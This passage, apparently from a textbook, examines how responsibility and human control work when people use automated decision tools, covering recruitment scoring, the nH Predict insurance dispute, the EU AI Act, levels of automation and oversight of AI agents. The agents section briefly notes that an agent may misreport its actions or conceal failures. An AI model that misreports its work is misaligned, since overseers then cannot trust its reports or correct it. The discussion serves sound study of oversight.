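Matthias's argument is a reason not to let the program retrain itself in use. The vendor could instead freeze it and release a new version twice a year, after a named data scientist had tested it and accepted the results. The company would wait longer for improvements, including corrections to a bias nobody had noticed, but someone would know how the program behaved when it gave the applicant a 41.

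## When is it fair to hold the user responsible?

The rejection letter in the recruitment case carries the recruiter's name, so the applicant will write to her, and the directors may well discipline her if a newspaper reports the story. Whether she deserves that depends on knowledge and control, two of the usual conditions for responsibility. Both go back to Aristotle, who excused people for some of what they do in ignorance or under compulsion. It is fair to blame her for the rejection only if she knew, or could reasonably have found out, that something was wrong with it, and only if she could have decided otherwise.

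### What the user needs at the moment of decision

The recruiter formally meets both conditions, because she can open any file and invite anyone she likes, but she has only one day to handle 1,000 applications.

To recognise a bad recommendation, she needs information about the applicant and about the program. If the vendor never told her that the score predicts whom past managers would have hired, she may reasonably take a 41 to mean that the woman can't do the job. She also needs the competence to use this information. She has to know when a score is likely to be wrong, but she doesn't have to understand the code, just as a nurse doesn't have to understand the electronics of a thermometer. Finally, she needs time, and an eight-hour day without breaks leaves about 29 seconds for each application.

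To have control, a user needs the authority to reject the system's recommendation. The recruiter has it if she can invite someone from the bottom of the list without asking anyone. An employee who can only suggest an exception to her superior has much less control, and it would be unfair to blame her for the superior's answer. Rejecting the recommendation must also not be much harder than accepting it. The bank that requires a written defence of every loan granted against a red light adds a little work each time an officer overrides the system this way, and over several hundred files that probably changes what officers decide.

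Most users have some of these things and lack others, so responsibility comes in degrees. A recruiter who would lose a small bonus has a poor excuse for turning down people she knows to be qualified. One who would lose her job has a better excuse, though we can expect users to risk more when a wrong decision would do more harm to the affected person. Users may also be to blame for what they lack. A nurse who deletes, unread, an email about the triage tool's errors with elderly patients can't plead ignorance when the tool makes such an error. Users who have too little time to decide well can usually still report the problem. Once the recruiter has told the directors that nobody can read 1,000 files in a day, they can no longer claim that they didn't know.

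Cañas (2022), in *AI and Ethics When Human Beings Collaborate With AI Agents*, ties a person's responsibility to how well she can supervise the machine she works with, but people are bad at supervising machines. He cites interviews in which 12 human factors specialists almost unanimously named monitoring as the main problem with automation. He also describes an experiment by Mishler and Chen with two kinds of alarm in an automated car. One alarm meant the driver had to take over. The other meant the car was trying to correct the error itself, and the driver had to indicate whether it was doing the right thing. Drivers responded faster and more accurately when they had to take over. Reading job applications is a different task, but the result suggests that checking a machine's work can be harder than doing the work. An employer who buys a tool to save time will probably allow less time for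 checking.

### Meaningful human control

Meaningful human control is a wider standard that applies to a whole arrangement of people and machines. The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven later adapted two conditions for it from a philosophical theory of free will. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022) tried to make these conditions usable for engineers.

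The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people in the circumstances. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare this to a thermometer, whose mercury rises and falls with the temperature but not with humidity. Someone could find out what the recruitment program tracks by changing one thing at a time in an application. If removing the career break raises the score sharply, but removing ten years of bridge design leaves it unchanged, the program tracks career breaks and not engineering experience.

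The tracing condition requires that the system's behaviour, capabilities and possible effects can be traced to at least one person who designs or interacts with the system and has a proper moral and technical understanding of it. A data scientist at the vendor could satisfy this condition even if the recruiter using the system had no idea what a score of 41 meant. So a system can be under meaningful human control even when its user is the wrong person to blame.

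Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues derive four properties from the two conditions. In one of their examples, job candidates answer set questions on video, and a program scores their words, tone of voice and facial expressions. The program learned from current employees' videos and yearly appraisals. The employer sets a pass mark, and neither the employer nor the candidates get an explanation of the scores.

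1. **The system has explicit moral limits.** Makers of automated cars already specify the roads and weather in which the car can drive itself. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want designers to add the conditions under which a system ought to operate. For hiring, relevant reasons include reducing discrimination and letting candidates decide how to present themselves. A company that took the second seriously might conclude that no program should score faces.
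2. **People and program have compatible representations of the task and of each other's limits.** An employer and a candidate may mean different things by "teamwork", and in the program it may amount to whatever facial expressions went with good appraisals.
3. **People have the ability and authority to act on their responsibility.** They can correct or overrule the program, and they have the skills, tools and time to do it.
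4. **What the program does is linked to decisions by people who are aware of their moral responsibility.** The company would record who set the pass mark and why.

The third property bears most directly on the user. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take from earlier work on human–machine systems a rule that can be written as

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability.

Nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. A manager who has the final say over hiring but approves the program's recommendations without assessing any candidates has more authority than ability. The company can correct this by giving her the time and files to assess them, or it can shift responsibility to whoever kept these from her. Nobody can measure responsibility, authority and ability on a common scale, so the rule can be used to identify people with too little authority or ability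 for what others expect of them, but not to calculate exact shares of blame.

The researchers, who came from engineering, philosophy, design and other fields, proposed the four properties through discussion and illustrated them with invented scenarios. They did not test the properties on working systems. They concede that the moral limits in the first property will stay blurred, because people disagree about them and much of what matters can't be quantified.

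### The moral crumple zone

Organisations often break the rule by moving authority and ability to the software and the people who configure it, while leaving responsibility with the user. The user then becomes what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone folds up in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the nearest human operator can similarly end up protecting the technology and the organisation behind it.

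One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. The pilots made mistakes, but the automation had also left them few chances to practise and then returned control to them at an especially difficult moment. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues address a similar danger when they insist that people should not serve as ethical or legal scapegoats.

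A user who was merely careless can also claim to be a crumple zone. To tell the difference, accident investigators ask whether other competent people in the same position, with the same information, would probably have done the same. If nine out of ten recruiters with one day to review 1,000 files would have read only the top of the list, dismissing this one won't help the next applicant. But if nine out of ten would have opened the woman's file, the recruiter bears some responsibility.

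### Clinicians with a target

In the recruitment case, the user knew too little. An American dispute over care for older patients is a harder test of the conditions, because many users were trained clinicians who thought the software was wrong and said so.

Medicare is the US government's health insurance, mainly for people over 65. Private insurers offer a taxpayer-funded alternative called Medicare Advantage. After a serious illness or operation, a patient may need weeks in a nursing home, and the insurer decides how long to pay. NaviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, manages this care for several insurers. Its program nH Predict estimates a patient's length of stay by comparing the patient with 6 million earlier patients.

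Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, report the case of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. The program estimated that she would need 16.6 days of care. On the 17th day her insurer stopped paying, although she could not dress herself or go to the bathroom without help. More than a year later, a federal judge ruled that the insurer owed her thousands of dollars.

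Two kinds of user handled cases like Walter's. A case manager collected the medical records, ran the program, and either asked for more days or recommended that payment end. A physician reviewer then made the final decision. According to internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained, case managers had a target of keeping patients' stays within 3 percent of the program's estimates in 2022 and within 1 percent in 2023. Former case managers said they could be disciplined or dismissed for missing the target.

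The company calculated the figure over all of a case manager's patients. If the program allotted ten patients a total of 100 days, they could stay 101. If one of them then developed an infection and needed six more days, only one of those days would be spare. The other nine would have to leave a combined five days early, unless some happened to go home or return to hospital sooner than expected. Under a target like this, case managers face a penalty for refusing the estimate even when everyone agrees that the patient needs to stay.

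The case managers did well on competence but badly on almost all of the other four requirements. Those Ross and Herman interviewed for the report on targets were licensed therapists with long experience in rehabilitation. They got some of the information they needed from patients and their records, but NaviHealth had published no study of the program's accuracy and would not say exactly where its data came from. One had 27 patients, but 40 in a recent week, which would leave about an hour for each in a normal working week. They had no authority to extend a stay, and Amber Lynch, one of the three, said the company fired her for missing performance goals, including the length-of-stay target and paperwork deadlines. In several cases her colleagues knew that the estimate was wrong because the patient still needed days of intravenous antibiotics, but physician reviewers overruled them.

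The physician reviewers had the authority that the case managers lacked, and the reporting mentions no length-of-stay target for the reviewers. A supervisor told complaining staff that one reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing." If that reviewer had time to read the notes and didn't, he is a better candidate for blame than any case manager. If he had hundreds of files a week, the question is whether the managers who set his workload are responsible. Whoever set the case managers' length-of-stay targets also bears some responsibility, since such targets predictably discourage requests for more care.

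UnitedHealth denies much of this. It told Ross and Herman that medical directors make adverse decisions using Medicare's criteria. It also said that the 1 percent target is a company-wide figure, one of several performance measures, and that supervisors do not apply it to individual patients. Some former employees found nH Predict useful for understanding a patient's needs and objected only to how managers used it. The case against the company so far rests on documents that reporters have seen and interviews with a few former employees, who may not be typical.

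The families of patients sued in November 2023, and the case has not yet settled who is right. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) repeats the claim about the 1 percent target but cites STAT for it, so it adds no independent evidence. In February 2025 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota, in its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaces them, but let two claims about the insurance contract proceed. The judge had to treat the families' allegations as true at that stage, so the ruling does not establish that they are. In March 2026 the court ordered the company to produce, at least in part, documents in six of the seven categories the families had requested, as Becker's reported in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. In August 2026 the families filed their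 *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), as the two sides were still arguing over whether the company could add a new defence.

*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, explains that the complaint's best-known number, a "90% error rate", is the share of appealed denials that were later reversed. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the rate among all denials could be much lower. The complaint also claims that only 0.2 percent of patients appeal, but that figure comes from a study of a different kind of insurance. For Medicare Advantage as a whole in 2023, the newsletter reports that patients appealed about 12 percent of refused requests for approval and won more than 80 percent of those appeals. At those rates, at least 96 of every 1,000 refusals were reversed, and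 the figures don't show how many of the 880 that nobody appealed were wrong. Even 96 reversals in 1,000 is a lot when each may mean that a sick person has gone without care or paid for it herself.

### Feeling responsible

Lynch told angry families that she was only a messenger, since a physician made the final decision. If responsibility depends on authority, she was largely right. But she said she felt terrible and found it hard to look patients in the eye when they knew why she had come. Another former employee described herself as part of a gear "that's grinding out savings".

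How responsible users feel is a poor guide to how responsible they are. The person who sits with the patient may feel the most responsible, while the person who sets the target from another city may hardly feel responsible at all. A reviewer who signs denials that a program prepared may feel that he has decided nothing, but he is responsible for them because only he could have stopped them.

Designers still have a reason to care whether users feel responsible, because a user who does is probably more likely to open the file. But an employer shouldn't try to produce only the feeling. An on-screen message such as "You are responsible for this decision" would have made Lynch's job more miserable without giving her patients any extra days.

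The case also exposes a weakness in the tracking condition. If the former employees are right, the whole process responded very well to the reasons of executives who wanted shorter stays, but badly to those of patients and therapists. The executives may have understood the system well enough to satisfy the tracing condition too. Meaningful human control therefore protects patients only if their reasons count among the relevant ones, and somebody has to decide whose reasons are relevant before anyone can test for such control.

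### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act divides the task of making human oversight possible between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer. These rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software for recruitment, credit scoring and emergency triage. Article 14 sets out the provider's oversight duties, and Article 26 sets out the deployer's. Neither article imposes duties on an employee who merely works with the system.

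| What the user needs | Provider (Article 14) | Deployer (Article 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Build the system so that overseers can understand its capacities and limits and interpret its output | Follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system works |
| Competence | Enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice despite contrary evidence | Choose overseers with the necessary competence and training |
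| Time | Not mentioned | Give "necessary support", which may include time |
| Authority to refuse | Enable overseers to disregard, override or reverse the output | Give overseers the necessary authority |
| No penalty for refusing | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The last row shows the most serious omission. A European company with a target like NaviHealth's could train its staff, give them an override button and tell them in writing that they may use it. A court might still find that staff do not really have the power to override if they lose their jobs for using it, but the wording of the articles leaves this open.

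These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. According to the National Law Review, the amendments entered into force in July 2026 and moved the start to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and the later one is for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

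Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation already restricts fully automated decisions. Where the law permits such a decision on the basis of a contract or consent, the affected person can demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the result. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) points out that most AI systems probably escape this rule because a person is involved somewhere, and that the affected person may then learn very little. The paper goes too far when it suggests that she has no protection under the regulation, since she can still ask any organisation for the personal data it holds about her. The SCHUFA ruling also narrowed the gap by treating a credit score as a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. But organisations still have an incentive to place a person between the software and the decision, whether or not that person has time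 to think, because this lets them avoid some duties.

### Who benefits from a duty of oversight?

Ben Green, whom Wilson and colleagues quote at length, argues that rules requiring human oversight do harm. The rules depend on people overseeing algorithms effectively, which the evidence doesn't show they can do. They also let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability", because there is always an overseer who should have caught the error. Wilson and colleagues call the vaguest version of this "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, where a company announces that there is a human in the loop but doesn't say what the human does.

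They support the argument with a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone, and the losses were in tasks that involved making decisions. This is a demanding comparison, because a person with an AI system can do worse than the system alone and still do better than she would have without it. The result is strong evidence against the claim that adding a human makes an accurate system more accurate. It is weaker evidence against human oversight itself, which may have other purposes, like giving the affected person somebody to talk to.

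Supporters of oversight duties can reply that Green is criticising a badly written duty. A rule that only requires a person to be present does shift blame to that person. Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act, however, require the provider and the deployer to give the overseer what she needs, and an organisation that has to do this may find that its product has to change. For example, a vendor has to work out what a score means before it can enable an overseer to interpret it.

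In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) accepts that system design matters but thinks the AI Act concentrates too much on the relationship between one person and one machine. In her view, professionals learn to judge by working with others, so an overseer needs colleagues who will disagree, developers who listen, and contact with the people affected. An AI system that seems certain may make an overseer less likely to ask a colleague. NaviHealth's staff had colleagues who shared their concerns, and several complained about the antibiotic cases in internal messages, but they could not change the result. Users therefore need authority as well as good relationships with each other.

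The nH Predict lawsuit supports both sides. UnitedHealthcare's insurance documents state that its clinical staff and physicians make the coverage decisions. As Green would predict, the company can point to these people when anyone says that a computer decided. But the statement is also a promise, and the surviving claims are about whether the company kept it. An insurer that had promised nothing about who decides would have been harder to sue. According to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, the company asked the court to consider first only whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' cases, but the judge refused to split discovery this way.

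A duty of oversight mostly helps the organisation deploying the tool, rather than patients and applicants, unless outsiders can check whether the overseer had a real chance to decide. This suggests that the burden of proof should lie with the deployer. Before it blames a user for following bad advice, it should have to show how many minutes she had for the case, what she could see, and what happened to colleagues who had refused similar advice. The deployer has these records or could have kept them, while the user usually doesn't have them. A low number of refusals would prove little on its own, because the tool may rarely be wrong.

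Some deployers will decide that meeting these requirements costs too much. The engineering company, for example, may decide it can't afford to have anyone read 1,000 applications. It should then stop naming the recruiter as the decision-maker and admit that the program rejects most applicants by itself. In Europe, it would have to show that the law allows it to automate the decision. If that permission rested on a contract or consent, the woman with the career break could require a person to look at her file.

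## Which parts of a decision should the system perform?

Before the engineering company's recruiter chose whom to invite, the program had done most of the narrowing from 1,000 applicants to 76. The company could still call her the decision-maker because she performed the last step. To judge such an arrangement, a designer has to know whether a person or the program performs each part of the decision. Researchers have been devising ways to describe this since the 1970s.

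Child protection is a harder case than recruitment. In an invented example, a council office receives 200 reports a week from teachers, doctors and neighbours who are worried about a child. It has enough staff to investigate 40. A social worker chooses them with the help of a program, and has time to read about 60 files properly. A needless investigation frightens a family, and failing to investigate a real case may leave a child in danger.

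### Ten levels of automation

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of how operators remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, sets out ten levels of automation. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) restates the scale in the form people usually cite, which is given below in slightly simpler words.

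1. The computer offers no help.
2. It presents all the options.
3. It narrows the options down to a few.
4. It suggests one option.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion, then carries it out.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and its own program determines whether the person hears about it.
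10. It decides and acts without regard to any person.

Up to level 4 the computer only advises. From level 5 it also carries out the action.

Sheridan explains in a later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, that he and Verplank wanted to counter the popular idea that a system is either automated or not. They never meant the scale to tell designers which level to choose. One weakness for that purpose is that it uses a single number to describe a whole decision. The council's program might search old records without any human involvement (level 10) and then leave the choice of families to the social worker (level 2).

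### Four stages of one decision

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens dealt with this by dividing a task into four stages, each with its own level of automation. The social worker's choice divides up like this:

| Stage | In the council office | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The program adds earlier reports, school attendance and police call-outs to each new report | High |
| Analysing it | The program gives each child a risk score from 1 to 20 and sorts the files by score | High |
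| Choosing | The social worker picks 40 reports to investigate | Low |
| Acting | She or a colleague phones the family and visits | None |

Designers who use the model first consider how automating a stage would affect the person, including her workload, her awareness of the situation and her skill. Then they consider how reliable the automation is and how much harm a mistake would do. The council's arrangement looks sensible on these grounds, because searching records is dull work that a computer does quickly and a visit needs a person.

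But because the table places all the automation before the choice, it can falsely reassure readers that the social worker is free to choose as she likes.

### How a ranking can settle the outcome

Suppose that 30 of the 200 children are in serious danger and that the program places 24 of them among its top 60. The social worker reads those 60 files and judges each correctly, so all 24 children get a visit. The other six are among the 140 files that nobody reads, and the office closes unopened reports after 14 days.

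The office did not investigate 160 reports that week. The social worker read and turned down 20 of them. The other 140 ranked too low to be read, which effectively turned them down, even though the program has never rejected anybody and the council can truthfully describe it as advisory. To save the six children, the social worker would have needed to read more files or different ones, because better judgement about the files already read would not have helped.

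The earlier stage, gathering information, can do the same thing less visibly. A mother who sees a therapist at a public clinic may have an entry in the council's records, while one who pays for a private therapist has none. If the program treats such entries as signs of risk, the first family moves up the list because the mother used a public service. The social worker can read the first mother's file with sympathy and discount the entry, but is unlikely to wonder about the second mother, whose file has dropped to number 112.

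The outcome that the score predicts also matters. Designers often choose one that the records contain, such as whether anyone will report the family again within a year, and a family with hostile neighbours will then score high. To learn how much a system decides, designers should therefore count the cases that never reach a person and find out why they don't, since the system's level on a scale of automation doesn't measure this.

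### Who sets the question?

The four stages begin once somebody knows what to decide. Bellenguez and colleagues instead divide a decision into three roles, which also cover the work before that point. The moderator recognises a problem, turns it into a clear question and keeps the process moving. The generator analyses data and builds possible solutions. The decider chooses one of them. A person, a program or a mixture of the two can fill each role.

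In the council office, the program is the generator and the social worker is the decider. The moderator is harder to identify. The program's designers and the head of the office once agreed on the question "Which 40 of this week's reports carry the highest risk?", and the program has listed 40 reports every Monday since.

Someone working by hand would sometimes change the question. If eleven reports from the same estate all mention children in freezing flats, she might stop asking which of the eleven mothers to investigate and ask why the council hasn't repaired the heating. Bellenguez and colleagues observe that people who find no satisfactory solution sometimes reframe the problem. Users of an automated process can't reconsider which data it covers or how it searches on every run, because they would have to repeat much of the analysis and lose the time that automation was supposed to save.

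The office could still reopen the question once a month. Somebody with the authority to change the answer would need to be involved, and that person should look at reports from across the list, because the eleven freezing flats may all have low scores.

### Separate scales for automation and control

These models leave open whether more automation has to mean less human control. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the ten levels have misled designers into thinking it does, and admits that one of his own textbooks also put human control and computer automation at opposite ends of a single scale. He notes that the Society of Automotive Engineers built the same trade-off into its six levels for self-driving cars. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected.

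Shneiderman replaces the single line from human control to automation with two scales, one for each. An airbag has high automation and low human control because nobody has time to approve its deployment. Playing the piano has low automation and high human control, which is what pianists want. A mousetrap is low on both. For complex and poorly understood tasks, Shneiderman usually aims for high levels of both. A surgical robot can achieve this by letting a surgeon make more precise incisions in organs that are hard to reach.

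A system can have too much automation or too much human control. Shneiderman treats the Boeing 737 MAX as a case of excessive automation. Its automatic flight-control system relied on a single sensor, the manual didn't describe the system, and pilots weren't trained to switch to manual control. His example of a safeguard against excessive human control is the lock that prevents pilots from engaging reverse thrust until sensors in the landing gear detect that the plane is on the ground.

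The council could give the social worker more control without reducing automation. She might re-sort all 200 files by the child's age, or correct a false police record and get a new score within seconds. She would then control the ranking as well as the final choice. But when the program's recommendation on whether to close a report conflicts with her judgment, giving the program more power leaves her with less. The two scales are therefore better for describing a whole task than for settling who makes the final decision. Shneiderman supports his framework with examples and well-known accidents rather than experiments comparing designs, so his claim that combining high control with high automation dramatically improves performance remains a promising hypothesis.

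### A gate or a switch

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) focuses on who has the final say, and classifies human involvement by what happens if the person does nothing.

A person's involvement is constitutive if the process can't produce a decision without her, and corrective if the process produces decisions by default but she can prevent or change them. On the ten-level scale, involvement changes from constitutive to corrective between level 5, where the computer waits for approval, and level 6, where it acts unless someone vetoes in time. This is only one step on the scale, but it changes the kind of role the person has. A mandatory signature counts as constitutive even if the person signs without reading.

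The social worker has both kinds of involvement. No family gets a visit unless she picks its report, so her involvement in investigations is constitutive. Reports close automatically if nobody opens them, so she can at most correct the decision not to investigate. A claim by the council that a social worker makes every decision would be true of the 40 visits but false of the 140 unread files. Baum and Laux likewise point out that the kind of involvement depends on which process one looks at. For example, a car may need its driver's confirmation to change lanes but choose its own route around a traffic jam.

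Whether the system should wait for a person's approval or act unless someone objects depends partly on whether acting or failing to act is more dangerous. Taking a child away from her parents should require approval, because if the responsible person is ill or distracted, the child stays at home until somebody has considered the case. The opposite default is safer when a baby has an unexplained fracture. The program could put every such report on the visit list automatically and let a social worker remove it if she has a good reason, so that an oversight leads to an unnecessary visit rather than an injured baby.

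The number of cases also matters, because a person who has to approve 200 decisions a week may approve them all without thinking. Baum and Laux argue that someone who is well prepared to intervene can provide stronger protection than someone who must sign every decision without reading it. They apply this to European law, where Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation seems to require a person to approve each decision, while Article 14 of the AI Act requires corrective oversight.

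Corrective involvement also varies in its timing:

- **Synchronous.** The person can intervene before a decision takes effect. A second social worker might read 20 of the 140 low-ranked files each week, chosen at random, before they close. Each of the six endangered children would then have one chance in seven of being in her sample.
- **Asynchronous.** The person reviews decisions after they have taken effect and changes how the system behaves in future. If the second social worker reads the same 20 files after they have closed, she comes too late to stop those decisions. But over four weeks she would find three or four missed children on average, and might notice that none of them had a public health record.
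- **Anticipatory.** The person sets limits beforehand and revises them in the light of experience. The head of the office might rule that no report about a child under one may close unread. This covers every such baby without anybody watching, but only because someone thought of babies.

Making a person responsible for correcting the system has its own difficulties. Bainbridge (1983) described the usual practice of automating ordinary operation and leaving the operator responsible for abnormal conditions, so the operator gets the cases that the automation handles worst. The person also needs to be able to judge cases independently of the system. Baum and Laux describe an intensive care clinician who has worked with an early-warning system for so long that its model has shaped her sense of which patients are in danger. She can override an alert, but she is no longer a fully independent check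 on the system.

For a similar reason, the person who runs a process is not the best person to oversee it. A social worker who picks 40 families from the top of the list every week has little occasion to ask whether the list is any good. Baum and Laux recommend that someone else, at a different level of the organisation, review the overall pattern. They offer definitions and examples but no measurements, so how much protection such a reviewer adds is still unknown.

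### Is a person with a program better than either alone?

A council might keep the social worker in her role because it expects her judgement and the program's score to be more accurate together than either is alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this expectation more generally in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, the review that Wilson and colleagues cite against oversight duties. They calculated 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together.

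Their measure is Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average results divided by the standard deviation (how much individual results typically vary), with a correction for small samples. A *g* of 0.5 means one arrangement did better by half a standard deviation. A negative value means the combination did worse.

| Comparison | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
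| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, when people chose between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, when people created something open-ended | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, when people were better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, when the AI system was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

So people usually did better with an AI system than without one, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The last two rows differ most. In one set of experiments with the same interface, people alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy, the AI system with 73 percent and the two together with 69 percent. With pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the system 73 percent and the combination 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a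 task also know better when to trust the system. This fits the numbers, but they did not test it.

The researchers picked the better performer after seeing the results, but a council has to guess beforehand which will do better. When the two are close, picking the winner afterwards also slightly overstates how well it performs, because some of its lead may be luck.

In more than 95 percent of the combinations, the system gave its input and a person then made the whole decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and machines in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect might be a loss. There was almost no evidence at that point on whether dividing tasks helps, and Vaccaro and colleagues recommend more work on it.

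The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that included the AI system alone, they did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). This interval overlaps with the earlier one, so there is no good reason to think that combinations have become worse.

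This time, experiments that divided the work between the person and the AI had better results than the others, even when measured against the better of the two working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues call the finding exploratory, because experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too. The method also calls for caution, because AI agents found the papers, screened them and extracted the numbers. The researchers themselves checked samples of 30 papers at each step, which they describe as a sanity check. The new analysis also leaves out simple predictive models, so the older one remains the better guide to a risk score like the council's.

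Neither analysis implies that the council should let its program make the decision. A tool that predicts new reports most accurately may still be poor at finding children in danger, and a family can reasonably want a person to be accountable for a visit. But the results do call into question asking the social worker to redo the program's estimate. The program may be better at finding patterns in thousands of old files, while she is probably better at noticing on the phone that a child's story has changed since Tuesday. The council could have her concentrate on what the files don't contain, and then measure whether the office finds more of the children who need help.

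### When the system acts as well as advises

In the council office, people still make the phone calls and visits. But the council might buy an AI agent, which is a system, usually built on a language model, that carries out a series of steps with little human direction. If the agent searched the records, booked visits, wrote to parents and requested information from schools, the fourth stage, acting, would be automated too.

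The social worker can ignore a wrong risk score, but nobody can take back a letter in which an agent has told a violent father who reported him. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that agents also make oversight much harder. The user has only one output to check when the system gives a risk score, but with an agent she has to follow its plan, the tools it uses and the information it passes on, often faster than she can read and while trying to get her own work done with it. The agent's own account may not help, since it can misreport what the agent did or conceal a failure.

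Designers often respond by having the agent ask for approval. If it takes 12 steps for each of the 40 families and asks every time, the social worker gets 480 requests a week. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take 16 hours. She is more likely to start clicking "yes", which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. Developers already take similar shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite Dhanorkar and colleagues, who found that experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests.

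Careless approvals may even make later agents worse. If a developer counts each approval as a success and trains the next version on it, training will favour whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility but don't document a case.

They propose six groups of measures, some for the developer and some for the deployer:

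- Friction at important moments. The agent can't take a consequential step until the user has explicitly verified it.
- Careful choice of what needs approval. The designers specify what the agent may do alone, combine related steps into one review, and let software check whatever needs no judgement.
- Monitoring of the oversight itself. The deployer watches for falling review times, or plants known errors in the agent's output to see whether the user catches them.
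- Training, which includes regularly doing the task without the agent.
- Limits on workload, such as compulsory breaks, rotation between tasks and shared shifts.
- Suitable roles. The overseer knows the work, doesn't benefit from approving the output, and has no productivity target that punishes careful checking.

The second group does the most to divide the work. The council might let the agent search records and draft letters freely but require approval for anything that leaves the office. If three of the 12 steps need approval, 120 approval requests remain, which take four hours instead of 16. In Baum and Laux's terms, this combines anticipatory limits with a gate. They expect anticipatory oversight to matter more for agents, because an agent may act too quickly and on too large a scale for anyone to intervene case by case.

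Letting the agent search on its own also carries a risk. If it misspells a surname, finds nothing and writes "no earlier reports", the social worker may approve a reassuring letter that she would have stopped had she known about two earlier injuries. She approved every outgoing action, but the error occurred at the first stage, during the search. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking an agent's summaries against the raw log of its actions, which would show the misspelled surname.

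Monitoring creates its own problems. It is a form of workplace surveillance, and a manager could use the data in staff appraisals. If review time became a target, people could meet it by leaving a file open without reading it. Planted errors are harder to game, but a child protection office would have to remove each one before anyone contacted a family.

Some people think that users will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that she has to authorise. That difference is real, but users may still adapt. After a few months, the social worker may well know that the agent's bookings are reliable and its summaries aren't. The danger is that she learns this from mistakes that have already reached a family.

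Others expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues accept that better tools would help, but a clear log is of little use to someone who has been approving requests for six hours. Still others expect agents to become so well aligned with human wishes that nobody needs to watch them. Mitchell and colleagues reply that no agent can satisfy everyone, because different users want conflicting things. For example, the school, the mother and the council may each want a different letter.

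They wrote a position paper and have not tested the six groups of measures together on a working agent. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that most research on oversight either uses artificial checking tasks in controlled studies or stays conceptual, and that researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI systems at work. Until researchers know more, a council has good reason to give an agent only the powers whose use its staff have time to check. If nobody can spare four hours a week for the 120 approvals, the agent can draft the letters and a person can send them.

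## What does the user's autonomy require of the system?

If the council lets an agent draft letters but leaves the social worker to send them, she keeps her autonomy in one sense, because no letter goes out unless she chooses to send it. Writers on decision support also use "autonomy" in other senses, and a system can protect it in one sense while reducing it in another.

- **Having options.** The user can choose between several courses of action, and none of them carries a penalty so heavy that she can't realistically take it.
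- **Governing oneself.** The user decides by values that are her own and thinks clearly enough to act on them.
- **Being competent in a domain.** The user can make informed judgements in one field of work, such as prescribing painkillers.

Having options doesn't make a user competent to choose among them. A doctor may be free to prescribe any drug but no longer able to compare drugs without a program. Competence doesn't guarantee options either, since a skilled doctor may work in a hospital that stocks only one drug.

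### Autonomy within one field of work

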